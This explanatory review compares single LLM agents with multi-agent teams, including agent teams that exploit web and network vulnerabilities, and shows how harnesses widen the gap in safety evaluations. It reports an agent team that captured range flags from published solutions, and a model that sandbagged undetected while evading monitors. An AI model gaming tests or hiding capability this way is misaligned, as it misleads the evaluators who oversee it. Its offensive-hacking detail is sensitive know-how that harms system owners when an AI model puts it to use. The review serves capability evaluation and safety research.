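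Kim and colleagues also checked the 45% rule on 16 model-benchmark pairs from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it matched the results in 15. This evidence is limited because each configuration had only 20 tasks, so the results are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and because both benchmarks were part of the data behind the regression.

The study reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. These are trace-level figures, which estimate from the tokens in a run how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't mean that an independent team makes 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the task-level figure, the team's failure rate divided by the lone agent's, at 1.1 to 1.3. On the average success rates they report, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and lone agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18.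 For centralized teams the ratio is almost exactly 1.

The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret for independent teams, because their agents exchange no messages and have no coordination failures in the same study's error count. The figure has no significant effect on success by itself in the regression (p = 0.658). It gives some reason to prefer a team with a reviewer to one without, but the task-level ratio is a better guide to how often a team will fail.

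### An argument from information theory

Tran and Kiela argue that, in principle, a single agent should do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that reach the agent that writes the team's answer.

1. The agents produce M from C. In symbols M = g(C), where g can involve chance but adds no outside evidence about Y.
2. Processing cannot add information. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, and it gives I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y.
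3. An ideal predictor with C can match any predictor with M. It can generate the messages itself, by applying g to C, and then follow the team's decision rule. If Pₑ(X) is the lowest error rate that any predictor could reach from X, then Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M).
4. The lone agent is such an ideal predictor and makes perfect use of everything in its context.

In the annual-report example, an agent that has read all three reports could write the summaries itself and then compare them. The summaries contain no information that isn't in the reports.

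Steps 2 and 3 are sound, so the argument depends on the two assumptions about agents. Tran and Kiela themselves question step 4, because real models overlook material in long or noisy contexts. The theorem guarantees that C contains at least as much information as M, but it doesn't guarantee this for C̃, the part of the context that the model uses effectively. A team can therefore beat a single agent if its messages pick out relevant facts that the single agent misses.

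The proof also does not include a token budget. Pₑ is the best error rate possible with unlimited computation, but a real model may need far more tokens to reason from three full reports than from three summaries. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi raises the same caveat about a similar theorem in PACE. Only experiments can therefore show whether a single agent does better on an equal budget.

Step 1 fails when subagents use tools to gather evidence that the lone agent never sees. Under the theorem in PACE, when each agent has some private evidence, messages can add information only if that evidence, taken together, bears on the answer beyond what all the agents already know. One agent's evidence may look useless by itself. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two tosses reveal nothing about the answer, but all three settle it.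 A lone agent that saw all three would do just as well, so a team has an advantage in information only when no single agent can hold or find all the evidence.

### Equal caps on thinking

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on multi-hop questions, in which each fact leads to the next, such as "Where was the director of this studio's first film born?" They used the FRAMES and MuSiQue question sets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each system had a cap on its thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. Teams had to divide the cap among their members.

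The main team was sequential. A planner split the question into steps, one agent worked on each step and passed its result on, and an aggregator gave the final answer. In another team, two agents debated. In a third, four agents worked in parallel with different roles, such as extracting facts or looking for pitfalls. The table shows accuracy averaged over the models and question sets.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
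|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the results at the 100-token cap because the models produce no useful reasoning within that limit. At caps of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the highest average accuracy. The debate and parallel-roles teams come close at the highest caps, but systems with the same cap can use different numbers of tokens. On FRAMES with a 10,000-token cap, Qwen3-30B used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens as a single agent and 4,850 in the parallel-roles team, with accuracies of 26.3% and 27.1%, respectively.

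Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is a partial exception. At 5,000 tokens, debate reached 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to first weigh several readings of the question, it reached 45.5% (95% interval 43.8% to 47.5%), so a better prompt may explain most of the difference. The budgets for the Gemini models are also approximate, because Google treats the requested amount as a guide. Teams tended to show more reasoning than single agents for the same requested budget, which should have helped the teams.

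The two approaches fail on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 1,000-token cap on MuSiQue, the sequential team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. On the 72 questions, the team's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's (9.5 against 4.8). On the 124 questions, the team had often drifted from the question, and in 23 cases the correct answer appeared in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

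Tran and Kiela also tested the prediction that teams gain an advantage when context use gets worse. They corrupted the reasoning text of Qwen3-30B before it wrote its answer. With 30% of the text masked or replaced with random tokens, the single agent still performed better. At 70%, the sequential team did. When they instead deleted text or added irrelevant sentences, the team gained no clear advantage at any level. A team seems to help most when misleading material is mixed in with the relevant material, but the corruption was artificial and the experiment used only one model.

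Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, measured budgets in model calls instead of thinking tokens. They used an automatic search to improve the prompts of a lone agent and of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, all running the same 7-billion-parameter model. Both searches had the same number of calls. On 134 household tasks in the text world ALFWorld, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the lone agent 75.4% (p = 0.80). The budgets were equal only during the search. In the final test, the team used 32.2 calls per task and the lone agent 18.0, so the team did not do significantly better even with more calls.

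The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. By comparison, improving the lone agent's prompt raised its success rate by 9.7 points. On 80 shopping tasks, the team scored lower than the lone agent (0.185 against 0.245), though this difference could be chance (p = 0.12). These results come from a single small model, so they are weak evidence about today's frontier models, which may be better at playing distinct roles.

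The audit in PACE covers more systems, with 516 multi-agent configurations that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected from nine published studies. On average, teams scored 3.2 points below a single answer and 4.2 points below baselines that used several samples or a matched budget. In 123 cases, a team beat a single answer and the same study also reported a baseline with several samples. The team's advantage disappeared against that baseline in 53 of these cases but survived in the other 70, so extra samples don't explain every gain. The nine studies seem to include those of Kim and colleagues and of Tran and Kiela, so the audit partly counts the same evidence again.

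### A gain that extra calls did not explain

The strongest evidence for organization comes from *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave seven models, including some of the newest, 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases, documents and the web. The single agent had all the tools. In the team, a planner without tools split each question among specialist agents, and a verifier accepted each result or sent it back.

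The effect of the team depended on how each model behaved when it worked alone.

| Behaviour when working alone | Models | Change in accuracy with a team | Cost with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigates the data before answering | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| Often answers without looking | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Looks, but gives up early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

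Working alone, GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the tasks without using any tools, although its prompt told it to compute answers from the data. To test whether a larger budget would fix this, Sourati and colleagues forced the agent either to act before answering or to make as many calls as the team. These measures closed at most 37% of the gap with the team. The agent typically ran one action and then repeated its earlier answer. In the team, the planner requested evidence and the specialists had to return it.

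By the PACE rule, this counts as a real gain from organization when budgets are measured in model calls. But extra calls can't help an agent that doesn't use them. A lone agent whose harness rejected any answer without supporting evidence would be a stronger baseline and might recover much of the gain. Even with a team, GPT-5.5 was less accurate (58.1%) than GPT-6 Astra alone (69.6%).

The results only partly fit the 45% rule. The three models that investigate scored above 60% alone and lost accuracy in a team, as the rule predicts. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores alone, 21% and 25%, and working in a team raised GPT-5.5's score by 35 points and Gemini's by less than one. How much a team helps a low-scoring model seems to depend more on why it scores low than on the score itself.

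Strong models lost accuracy partly because of the verifier, which approved 87% of their wrong answers. It also rejected good evidence. One question asked whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in four calls. In the team, the verifier would not accept a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a substitute for fraud data, and after 41 calls the team reported that it couldn't determine the answer. The share of expected intermediate steps that strong models completed rose by 11 points with a team, so scoring the process would have shown an improvement.

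### The threshold in customer service

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested whether the 45% rule holds in a setting that Kim and colleagues hadn't tried. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer under a written company policy. The score depends mainly on the final state of the database or the customer's device. The study covers airline, retail and telecom tasks, six models and about 7,950 conversations.

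The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that read and changed the database, and an adviser on company policy. Yang and Shi limited the tokens the team could write in each conversation, based on the lone agent's use. They didn't match total tokens, because in a pilot the lone agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Matching the total would mostly have penalized the team for giving each agent its own copy of the instructions.

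In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points below the lone agent on average, with a 95% interval of 12 to 44 points. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task type that passed the basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In two combinations, the rule predicted a gain because the lone agent was weak, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the lone agent on these two, and its median token use was 5.5 times as high. The team also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, which was the main reason for having an adviser.

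However, the team had a serious flaw. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. The flaw violated one of the study's pre-registered conditions. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full experiment with it, so a better team might lose by less or even win. Results also varied with the simulated customer. In the combination closest to the 45% mark, the team tied with one simulator and gained 10 points with another.

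Yang and Shi also raise a statistical problem with tests of the rule. The gain is the team's score minus the lone agent's, so if the lone agent does badly by chance, the gain is too high. Low baselines will therefore tend to go with large gains even when teams have no real effect. When Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's capability on other task types, their estimate was too imprecise to show whether the gain falls as capability rises. They also point out that Kim and colleagues' check on 16 pairs compared the lone agent with the best of four teams, which a builder can't identify in advance.

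The 45% figure therefore doesn't work as a general rule for when to add agents. A high single-agent score still suggests that a team may not be worth its cost, but a low score isn't enough reason to build one.

### When a team helps

Teams are most likely to beat a single agent when agents can do the parts of a job separately and the job involves a lot of reading. Kim and colleagues gave Finance Agent and PlanCraft similar complexity scores (0.407 and 0.419), but teams did well on Finance Agent and badly on PlanCraft. This is because an analyst's question splits into revenue, costs and market conditions, while each step in crafting depends on the one before. The number of tools is a poorer guide to whether a team will help. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams are at a disadvantage on tasks with many tools, but that result also loses significance when they allow for having only six benchmarks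 (p = 0.205). Decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on WorkBench, which has 16 tools, and centralized teams did much worse on Terminal-Bench, which has two.

The agents also need to hold different evidence and share it successfully. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with an open-weight model on Hidden Profile, a task in which each agent sees only part of the evidence and the group must combine it. Debate beat a set of independent answers that had a smaller budget, but it did worse than a placebo condition with mismatched message content and worse than random guessing among the four options. The agents had a reason to communicate, but they failed to use the messages they received.

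A builder should also find out why a single agent fails before replacing it with a team. Sourati and colleagues recommend a team when the agent answers without investigating, but not when it already investigates. For agents that give up early, a written description of the available data raised accuracy by 4.6 points at 1.14 times the cost, which was a larger gain than the team gave, at a much lower cost.

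Small teams make better use of a fixed budget. In Kim and colleagues' data, the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so going from three agents to six about triples the turns. They estimate that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little of the budget left to reason well. In their tests on BrowseComp-Plus, the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and Gemini 2.5 Pro with fewer.

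If the budget allows only some of the agents to use a strong model, it should probably go to the subagents. Kim and colleagues built centralized teams that paired a strong and a weak model from the same company. For all three companies, the team scored 2 to 5 points higher when the subagents used the strong model. But all seven mixed centralized teams they tried scored below a team that used the stronger model throughout.

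## Agent teams that find and exploit software flaws

Attacking a website has several of the features that favour a team. There are many kinds of flaw to look for, a separate agent can look for each kind, and every page an agent opens adds a lot of text to its context. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its makers didn't intend. Exploiting it means producing that effect, which is harder than reporting that a flaw may exist. A zero-day is a flaw that the people running the software don't yet know about.

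In early 2024, a single agent running GPT-4 could exploit real flaws if researchers described them to it, but it mostly failed without a description. Its context filled up quickly, and it had trouble going back to try another line of attack after starting on one. HPTSA ("hierarchical planning and task-specific agents") was an early attempt to solve both problems with a team. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), first published in an earlier version in June 2024, gives the fullest account of it.

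### How HPTSA works

HPTSA has three levels. A planner explores the website and decides which pages and kinds of flaw to investigate. It sends instructions to a team manager, which chooses a specialist for each part of the job. The manager also reads what earlier specialists found, so it can rerun a specialist with more detailed instructions or pass the information to a different one.

There are six specialists. Four of them each handle one class of web flaw:

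- SQL injection, where a website passes a visitor's input to its database as a command
- cross-site scripting, where a page runs an attacker's script in another visitor's browser
- cross-site request forgery, where a logged-in user's browser sends a request the user didn't intend
- server-side template injection, where the server runs input as part of a page template

The fifth operates an automatic scanner called ZAP, and the sixth is a general web-hacking agent for everything else. All six have a browser, a terminal and file tools. Zhu and colleagues gave each specialist its own prompt and planned for five or six background documents each.

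One recorded attempt, on a content management system with two of the flaws in the test set, shows what the manager contributes. The manager first sent the cross-site scripting specialist with general instructions. On its first run the specialist logged in and stopped early, on its second it exploited a real flaw that wasn't in the test set, and on its third it found one that was. The SQL injection specialist then ran three times and found nothing. According to Zhu and colleagues, the manager used those failures to work out where to look next. It gave the request-forgery specialist narrower instructions, and that specialist exploited the second flaw on its first run. A single agent would have had to do the work of all these runs within one history.

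### What the team achieved

The test set has 14 real flaws in open-source web software, rated from medium to critical severity. All became public between February and May 2024, after the December 2023 training cutoff of the GPT-4 version tested. They were already public when the tests ran, so "zero-day" here means that the agents didn't know about them. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt the vulnerable software in isolated environments, checked that the agents didn't look the flaws up, and read the records of the runs to confirm each success. They also tailored the prompt for each flaw to include information the attack required, such as a user account, so the agents didn't always start as complete outsiders.

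HPTSA exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 18% of all its attempts succeeded (pass@1). These are 2.0 and 4.3 times the scores of the single agent without a description. ZAP and Metasploit, two conventional security tools, exploited none of the flaws. MetaGPT, the general-purpose agent team for software development, also exploited none, so having several agents was not enough by itself.

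Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of HPTSA to see which ones mattered. They mostly report the results as ratios, so the percentages below, except the full team's, are calculated from those ratios. The last column gives the number of successes out of 70 that would produce each percentage, assuming each setup made five attempts at each flaw.

| Setup, all with GPT-4 | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Implied successes in 70 attempts |
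|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% | 13 |
| General agents in place of specialists | about 9% | about 21% | 6 |
| Specialists without documents | about 9% | about 34% | 6 |
| Specialists chosen at random, no hierarchy | about 1% | about 7% | 1 |
| Single agent, no description | about 4% | about 21% | 3 |

Removing the hierarchy cut pass@1 by a factor of 13, by far the largest drop. Specialists chosen at random seem to have done even worse than the single agent, so their extra knowledge helped little without something to direct it. But Zhu and colleagues don't state how many specialists the random version started in each attempt. If it started only one or two while the full team could start many, part of the drop comes from having fewer tries, and the ablation overstates the value of planning.

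Information about the flaw helped more than using a team of agents. A single agent that received the flaw's description and location reached a pass@5 of about 76%. Two of HPTSA's failures are consistent with this, because the vulnerable part of the site was hard to find. In one, nothing on the website mentioned it, and in the other, no visible input field suggested an attack. The planner mainly helped agents choose among pages they could already see.

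### How far 14 flaws can support the result

A pass@5 of 42% corresponds to 6 of the 14 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 67%. The single agent's score corresponds to 3 flaws, with an interval of about 8% to 48%. Because both setups faced the same flaws, a fairer test uses only the flaws that one exploited and the other didn't. Even if HPTSA exploited the same three flaws as the single agent and three more, which is the best case for HPTSA, a sign test gives p = 0.25. For the team with and without its hierarchy (6 flaws against 1), the lowest possible p-value is 0.06.

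The difference in pass@1 looks more reliable. Thirteen successes in 70 attempts against three gives p ≈ 0.015, but this calculation wrongly treats the attempts as independent, when the five attempts at each flaw share whatever makes that flaw easy or hard. The direction of the result is plausible, and the recorded attempts show a mechanism for it, but the factors of 4.3 and 13 could easily be very different on another set of flaws.

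The two headline figures also show that some flaws were much harder for the team to exploit than others. If every attempt had the same 18% chance of success, the team would exploit a flaw within five attempts about 63% of the time (1 − 0.82⁵), but the actual figure was 42%. The counts implied by these figures suggest that the team succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts at six of the flaws and in none of 40 attempts at the other eight. If 13 successes fell at random among the 70 attempts, they would cover six flaws or fewer only about 0.6% of the time. Five more attempts at each flaw would probably have led to few additional flaws being exploited.

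It is also unclear whether the team and the single agent had equal budgets. HPTSA cost $4.39 per attempt. Zhu and colleagues compare this with $3.52 for a single agent, but that figure comes from an earlier study in which the agent had a description of the flaw. They give no cost for the single agent that HPTSA beat, which had no description. If its attempts also cost about $3.52, five team attempts would cost as much as about six single-agent attempts, and one extra attempt is unlikely to double the number of flaws exploited. But if the single agent gave up early and its attempts cost much less, a fair comparison would give it many more attempts.

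At an 18% success rate, each successful exploit cost about $24. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a human expert would cost $75, for 1.5 hours of work at $50 an hour. Their estimate doesn't account for how often the expert would fail, so it is rough at best.

### Why the first version gives different figures

The first version of the paper, by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) under the same title, reports a pass@5 of 53% (2.7 times the single agent's) and a pass@1 of 33.3% (4.5 times the single agent's). People still quote these figures, but the published version replaces them.

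The test set changed between the versions. The first version gives the total as 15 flaws, which fits the 53% figure (8 out of 15), but its tables list only 14. The published version replaces two of those 14 with new ones. Both new flaws have a severity rating of 9.1 out of 10, compared with 7.6 and 6.5 for the flaws they replaced. Severity measures the damage a flaw can do, so the higher ratings don't mean the new flaws are harder to exploit. The published version also adds a rule that the researchers must be able to exploit each flaw by hand.

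The harness also changed. The SQL injection specialist gained a dedicated tool that the first version had left out because of a time limit. This should have raised the score, so it can't explain the fall. Zhu and colleagues give no explanation, but with so few flaws, two replacements and chance could account for much of the fall.

The ablation results also changed between versions. Replacing the specialists with a general agent cut pass@1 fourfold in the first version and about twofold in the published version. The first version did not test the hierarchy, so there is no earlier result to compare with the thirteenfold figure.

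### Other models in the same harness

Zhu and colleagues also ran HPTSA with two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and neither exploited any flaws. Both kept trying the same wrong approach, and Llama refused 31% of the requests. A hierarchy evidently can't make up for a model that lacks the necessary skill or refuses requests.

OpenAI's o3, a newer model that reasons at length before it acts, didn't improve on GPT-4. It reached 36% pass@5 and 16% pass@1, one flaw fewer than GPT-4. In 30% of its attempts, it copied commands from the background documents without adapting them to the website. The documents had helped GPT-4, so a harness that helps one model can hinder another. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the match between model and harness changed results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where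 agents attack and defend at the same time.

### ARTEMIS against human testers

HPTSA attacked one web application at a time. A penetration test, in which an organization hires people to attack its own systems, usually covers a whole network. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compares human professionals with AI agents on a live network and introduces a multi-agent harness called ARTEMIS. According to *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), the network belonged to a university and had about 8,000 hosts, and ARTEMIS outperformed nine of the ten human participants. ARTEMIS also cost a fraction of what the humans did.

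This is more realistic than a set of rebuilt websites, but it is a limited measure of skill. Participants had up to ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests last one or two weeks, which put slow, thorough testers at a disadvantage. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so an agent lost little by setting off many alarms. The study also had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test. If ARTEMIS were no better than a typical participant, it would still finish first or second out of eleven 18% of the time.

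The study provides even less evidence about the value of a team of agents, because it compares ARTEMIS with people and leaves the comparison of agent architectures to future work. ARTEMIS may have done well because of its structure, the models inside it, or the ability of software to work for ten hours without getting tired.

### One agent, several agents and a team on the same network

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, from April 2026, compares architectures. Most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells security agents, and the others include staff of CYBER RANGES, which sells practice networks. These companies might benefit from results that show impressive attacks, but they have no obvious commercial reason to favour one architecture over another.

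A cyber range is a practice network for attack and defence exercises. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested three attacker configurations on Dante, a commercial range with 15 machines and 27 flags, which are hidden strings that prove an attacker got in. The single configuration is one agent. In the multi-agent configuration, a main agent decides how many others to start, and they work in parallel with separate contexts. The team configuration also lets the agents message each other. All three configurations have the same tools and about eight hours.

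| Model | Configuration | Most flags captured, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Single | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Multi-agent | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Team | 19, of which 14 were legitimate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Single | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multi-agent | 6 |
| alias2-mini (a small model for local use) | Team | 1 |

All three configurations tied on flags obtained through actual attacks. The team with Opus 4.6 had appeared to win, but the researchers found from its records that it had used solutions to Dante published online, and that only 14 of its flags came from actual attacks. Changing the model had a much larger effect than changing the configuration.

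The configurations had equal time, but several agents working in parallel would normally use more tokens than one, so a tie counts slightly against the teams. However, the team might have captured more flags by itself if it had spent all its time on attacks. Each result is also the configuration's best run. Opus 4.5's single agent captured 8 flags in the best of its ten runs, but at most one flag in eight of the others because of dropped connections and software faults. The study's text omits the 8-flag run and gives 6 flags as the best result for Opus 4.5, which hides that its single agent did better than its multi-agent version.

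Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless chose the team for their later experiments on larger networks, where it faced AI defenders. They chose it because it could coordinate work across different parts of a network. Such coordination may well be useful on a network with many separate segments, but Dante gives no evidence that it is.

### Hierarchies in simulated networks

*No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest recent comparison of attacking hierarchies. It covers 3,600 simulated attacks, 200 for each of 18 combinations of attacker and network. Every attacker has two levels, a planner and an executor. The planner uses a summary of the network to choose a tactic, a target area and a level of risk, and the executor turns that choice into individual actions. The planner normally chooses again every ten steps.

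The attackers differ in the kind of program they use at both levels. Some use policies trained by reinforcement learning, through trial and error in the simulation, while the others use language models with no training for the task. An attack succeeds if it disrupts at least one host, and trained AI defenders try to prevent this.

| Simulated network | Best learned policies | Foundation-Sec | gpt-oss | DeepHat |
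|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-4 (compact company network) | 78.5% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts | 0% | 55.0% | 19.5% | 0% |

The same two-level structure had success rates from 0% to 81%, depending on the models used in it and the network it ran on. Of two small language models specialized in security, Foundation-Sec and DeepHat, one was the best language model on all three networks and the other never succeeded.

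Every attacker found and broke into at least one host in every run, so their results differed only in later stages. On the 1,010-host network, the learned policies gained full administrator rights in at most 3.5% of runs. In CAGE-4, gpt-oss gained those rights in every run but caused a disruption in only 2% of them. The planner's timing also affected results, but not consistently. Learned policies that decided when to replan did best in CAGE-4 but worst on the 100-host network.

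The two Cyberwheel networks differ in layout, defenders and time limits as well as size, and on the larger one an attacker can't move beyond the part of the network where it starts. The results therefore don't show that language models are better on large networks. The models tested are also far weaker than current frontier models.

All 18 combinations in the study split the work between a planner and an executor. Without a single-agent baseline, the results can't show whether this split helped or hurt performance. They do show how much performance depends on the hierarchy's components, which is consistent with the open models scoring zero in HPTSA.

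### Whether newer models need the hierarchy

HPTSA was meant to compensate for GPT-4's limited context and trouble changing course. If newer models no longer have these weaknesses, a single agent should be able to carry out long attacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has the clearest evidence that they can. Its cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network with about 20 hosts in four subnets. A complete attack takes 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

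*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the harness in the original evaluation was a standard ReAct-style agent, which alternates between action and observation. It had the usual security tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run. The harness compacted the agent's context so that the agent could keep going, whereas HPTSA gave each specialist its own context.

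GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May 2026, AISI reported its score as 3 out of 10, a difference small enough to be chance. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's later tests use the same ranges and probably a similar harness, though its details may have changed.

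Repeated attempts are more useful here than they were for HPTSA, because every attempt targets the same network. At GPT-5.5's success rate of 3 in 10, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But each attempt can use 100 million tokens, and a real defender might notice the first failure. On average, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed about 22 of the 32 steps at the full budget, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

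The token budget seems to matter more for new models than for old ones. In April 2026, AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew, throughout the range it tested. GPT-4o, from the same generation as HPTSA's GPT-4, levelled off early, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Newer models can use a larger budget without a planner, but more tokens alone did little for models of GPT-4o's generation, so those models had more to gain from a harness that directed what they tried next.

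Open models have improved as well. In AISI's July 2026 results, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. Llama and Qwen had scored zero in HPTSA, whereas GLM-5.2 achieved its result without a team designed around classes of flaws.

In AISI's ranges, however, the attacker starts with access to the network, so they leave out the first break-in, which was HPTSA's task. They also have no active defenders or monitoring. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover both the first break-in and what follows. They built 1,148 practice networks in which an attacker must exploit three known flaws in a row, each on a deeper layer of the network. Four recent models attempted each network with the same interface, prompt and tools, for at most 300 turns or one hour.

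| Model | Complete attacks, flaws and credentials given | Complete attacks, only address and goal given |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.7% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.5% | 4.5% |

Finding the flaws is still the hard part, as it was for HPTSA. When Jiang and colleagues gave the models only the entry address and the goal, the best model's success rate fell by almost three quarters. Adding a map of the network raised it only to 20.1%. Naming the flaws and supplying the credentials restored most of the lost success.

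Even so, single models have become much better at the first break-in. In a separate set of runs, Kimi K3, given only the address and the goal, got past at least the first flaw about 46% of the time. GPT-4 working alone exploited the flaws in HPTSA's test set in about 4% of its attempts. The two test sets use different software, and the flaws in Jiang and colleagues' set date from 2010 to 2026, so Kimi K3's training data may have described many of them. The gap is still large enough that better models probably explain a good part of it.

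Agents still often fail partway through long attacks. Among runs that exploited the first flaw with full information, between 24.5% and 47% failed to complete the other two steps. Extra hosts also distracted the agents. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 lowered success by roughly 10 percentage points and raised tool calls by 51% to 74%. A planner that keeps track of the goal might help with both problems, but so might a longer time limit, since Kimi K3's median run already took 45 of the 60 minutes. GPT-5.6 Luna typically stopped after 27 minutes, so it may instead need a harness that makes it continue.

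Newer models can therefore carry out long attacks without a hierarchy, at least on undefended networks. It is unknown whether a hierarchy would improve them further, because neither AISI nor Jiang and colleagues reported results for a team of the same models with the same number of tokens. The three-way tie on Dante comes closest to a direct test, but it compares only the best run of each configuration.

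## Why a single-agent test can understate what a model can do

After a model is released, its users may have a better harness and a larger budget than its evaluators had. People who base a safety decision on a test therefore need to estimate how much higher the score could go.

### The elicitation gap

Let S(M, h, b) be the success rate of model M on a set of tasks, in harness h and with budget b. An evaluator picks one harness h₀ and one budget b₀, and measures S(M, h₀, b₀). An adversary can choose from a set A of harnesses and budgets, whose size depends on the adversary's money, skill and access. The best result within the adversary's reach is

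S*(M) = max S(M, h, b), over all (h, b) in A

and the elicitation gap is

G = S*(M) − S(M, h₀, b₀)

If A includes the evaluator's own combination, the adversary can do at least as well by copying it. G therefore can't be negative, and the test score is a lower bound on S*.

The bound fails if the evaluator's combination lies outside A, for example because the evaluator switches off safeguards that outside users can't switch off, or spends more than any realistic adversary would. It can also fail because a measured score is only an estimate. With few tasks, a lucky run can exceed the true rate, and if an evaluator tries twenty harnesses on the same tasks and reports the best score, that score partly reflects luck. A model can also score well without the skill, as the team on the Dante range did by finding the solutions online.

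A model can also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected in tests that pushed it to evade the company's monitors. A better harness might not correct for this, because a team of copies could underperform together.

If the adversary can retrain M, because its developer published the weights or someone stole them, the maximum must also include altered versions of M. Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare across tests. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* instead expresses the gain from a tool or harness as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

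### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches a hypothetical threshold of 30% pass@5 on the 14 web flaws that Zhu and colleagues used. GPT-4 as a single agent scores about 21%, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. HPTSA, which puts a planner and a manager over specialist agents, scores 42% with the same GPT-4 weights, so the promise would have required them.

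The single-agent test has an elicitation gap of at least 21 points here, more than twice the 9 points between its score and the threshold. The gap could be larger, since HPTSA is only one of the teams an adversary might build, and even a single agent does much better when given a description of the flaw.

Fourteen flaws are too few for a decision like this, though. Exploiting four flaws gives a success rate of 28.6%, and exploiting five gives 35.7%, so a single flaw determines whether the safeguards apply. Even if the true rates were 21% and 42%, repeating the test on 14 new flaws of the same kind would put the team below the threshold about 21% of the time and the single agent above it about 16% of the time. The example shows how a harness can reverse a decision, but applying a real threshold would require many more tasks.

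### Why evaluators can't just test the best harness

If the risk depends on the best combination of harness and budget, finding it by testing every combination is impractical, because even a modest set of design choices produces too many. Five communication arrangements, three team sizes, four sets of tools, five role prompts and three ways of handling long contexts make 900 harnesses. Making five attempts at each of 14 flaws with every harness would take 63,000 runs, or about $277,000 at HPTSA's cost of $4.39 per attempt.

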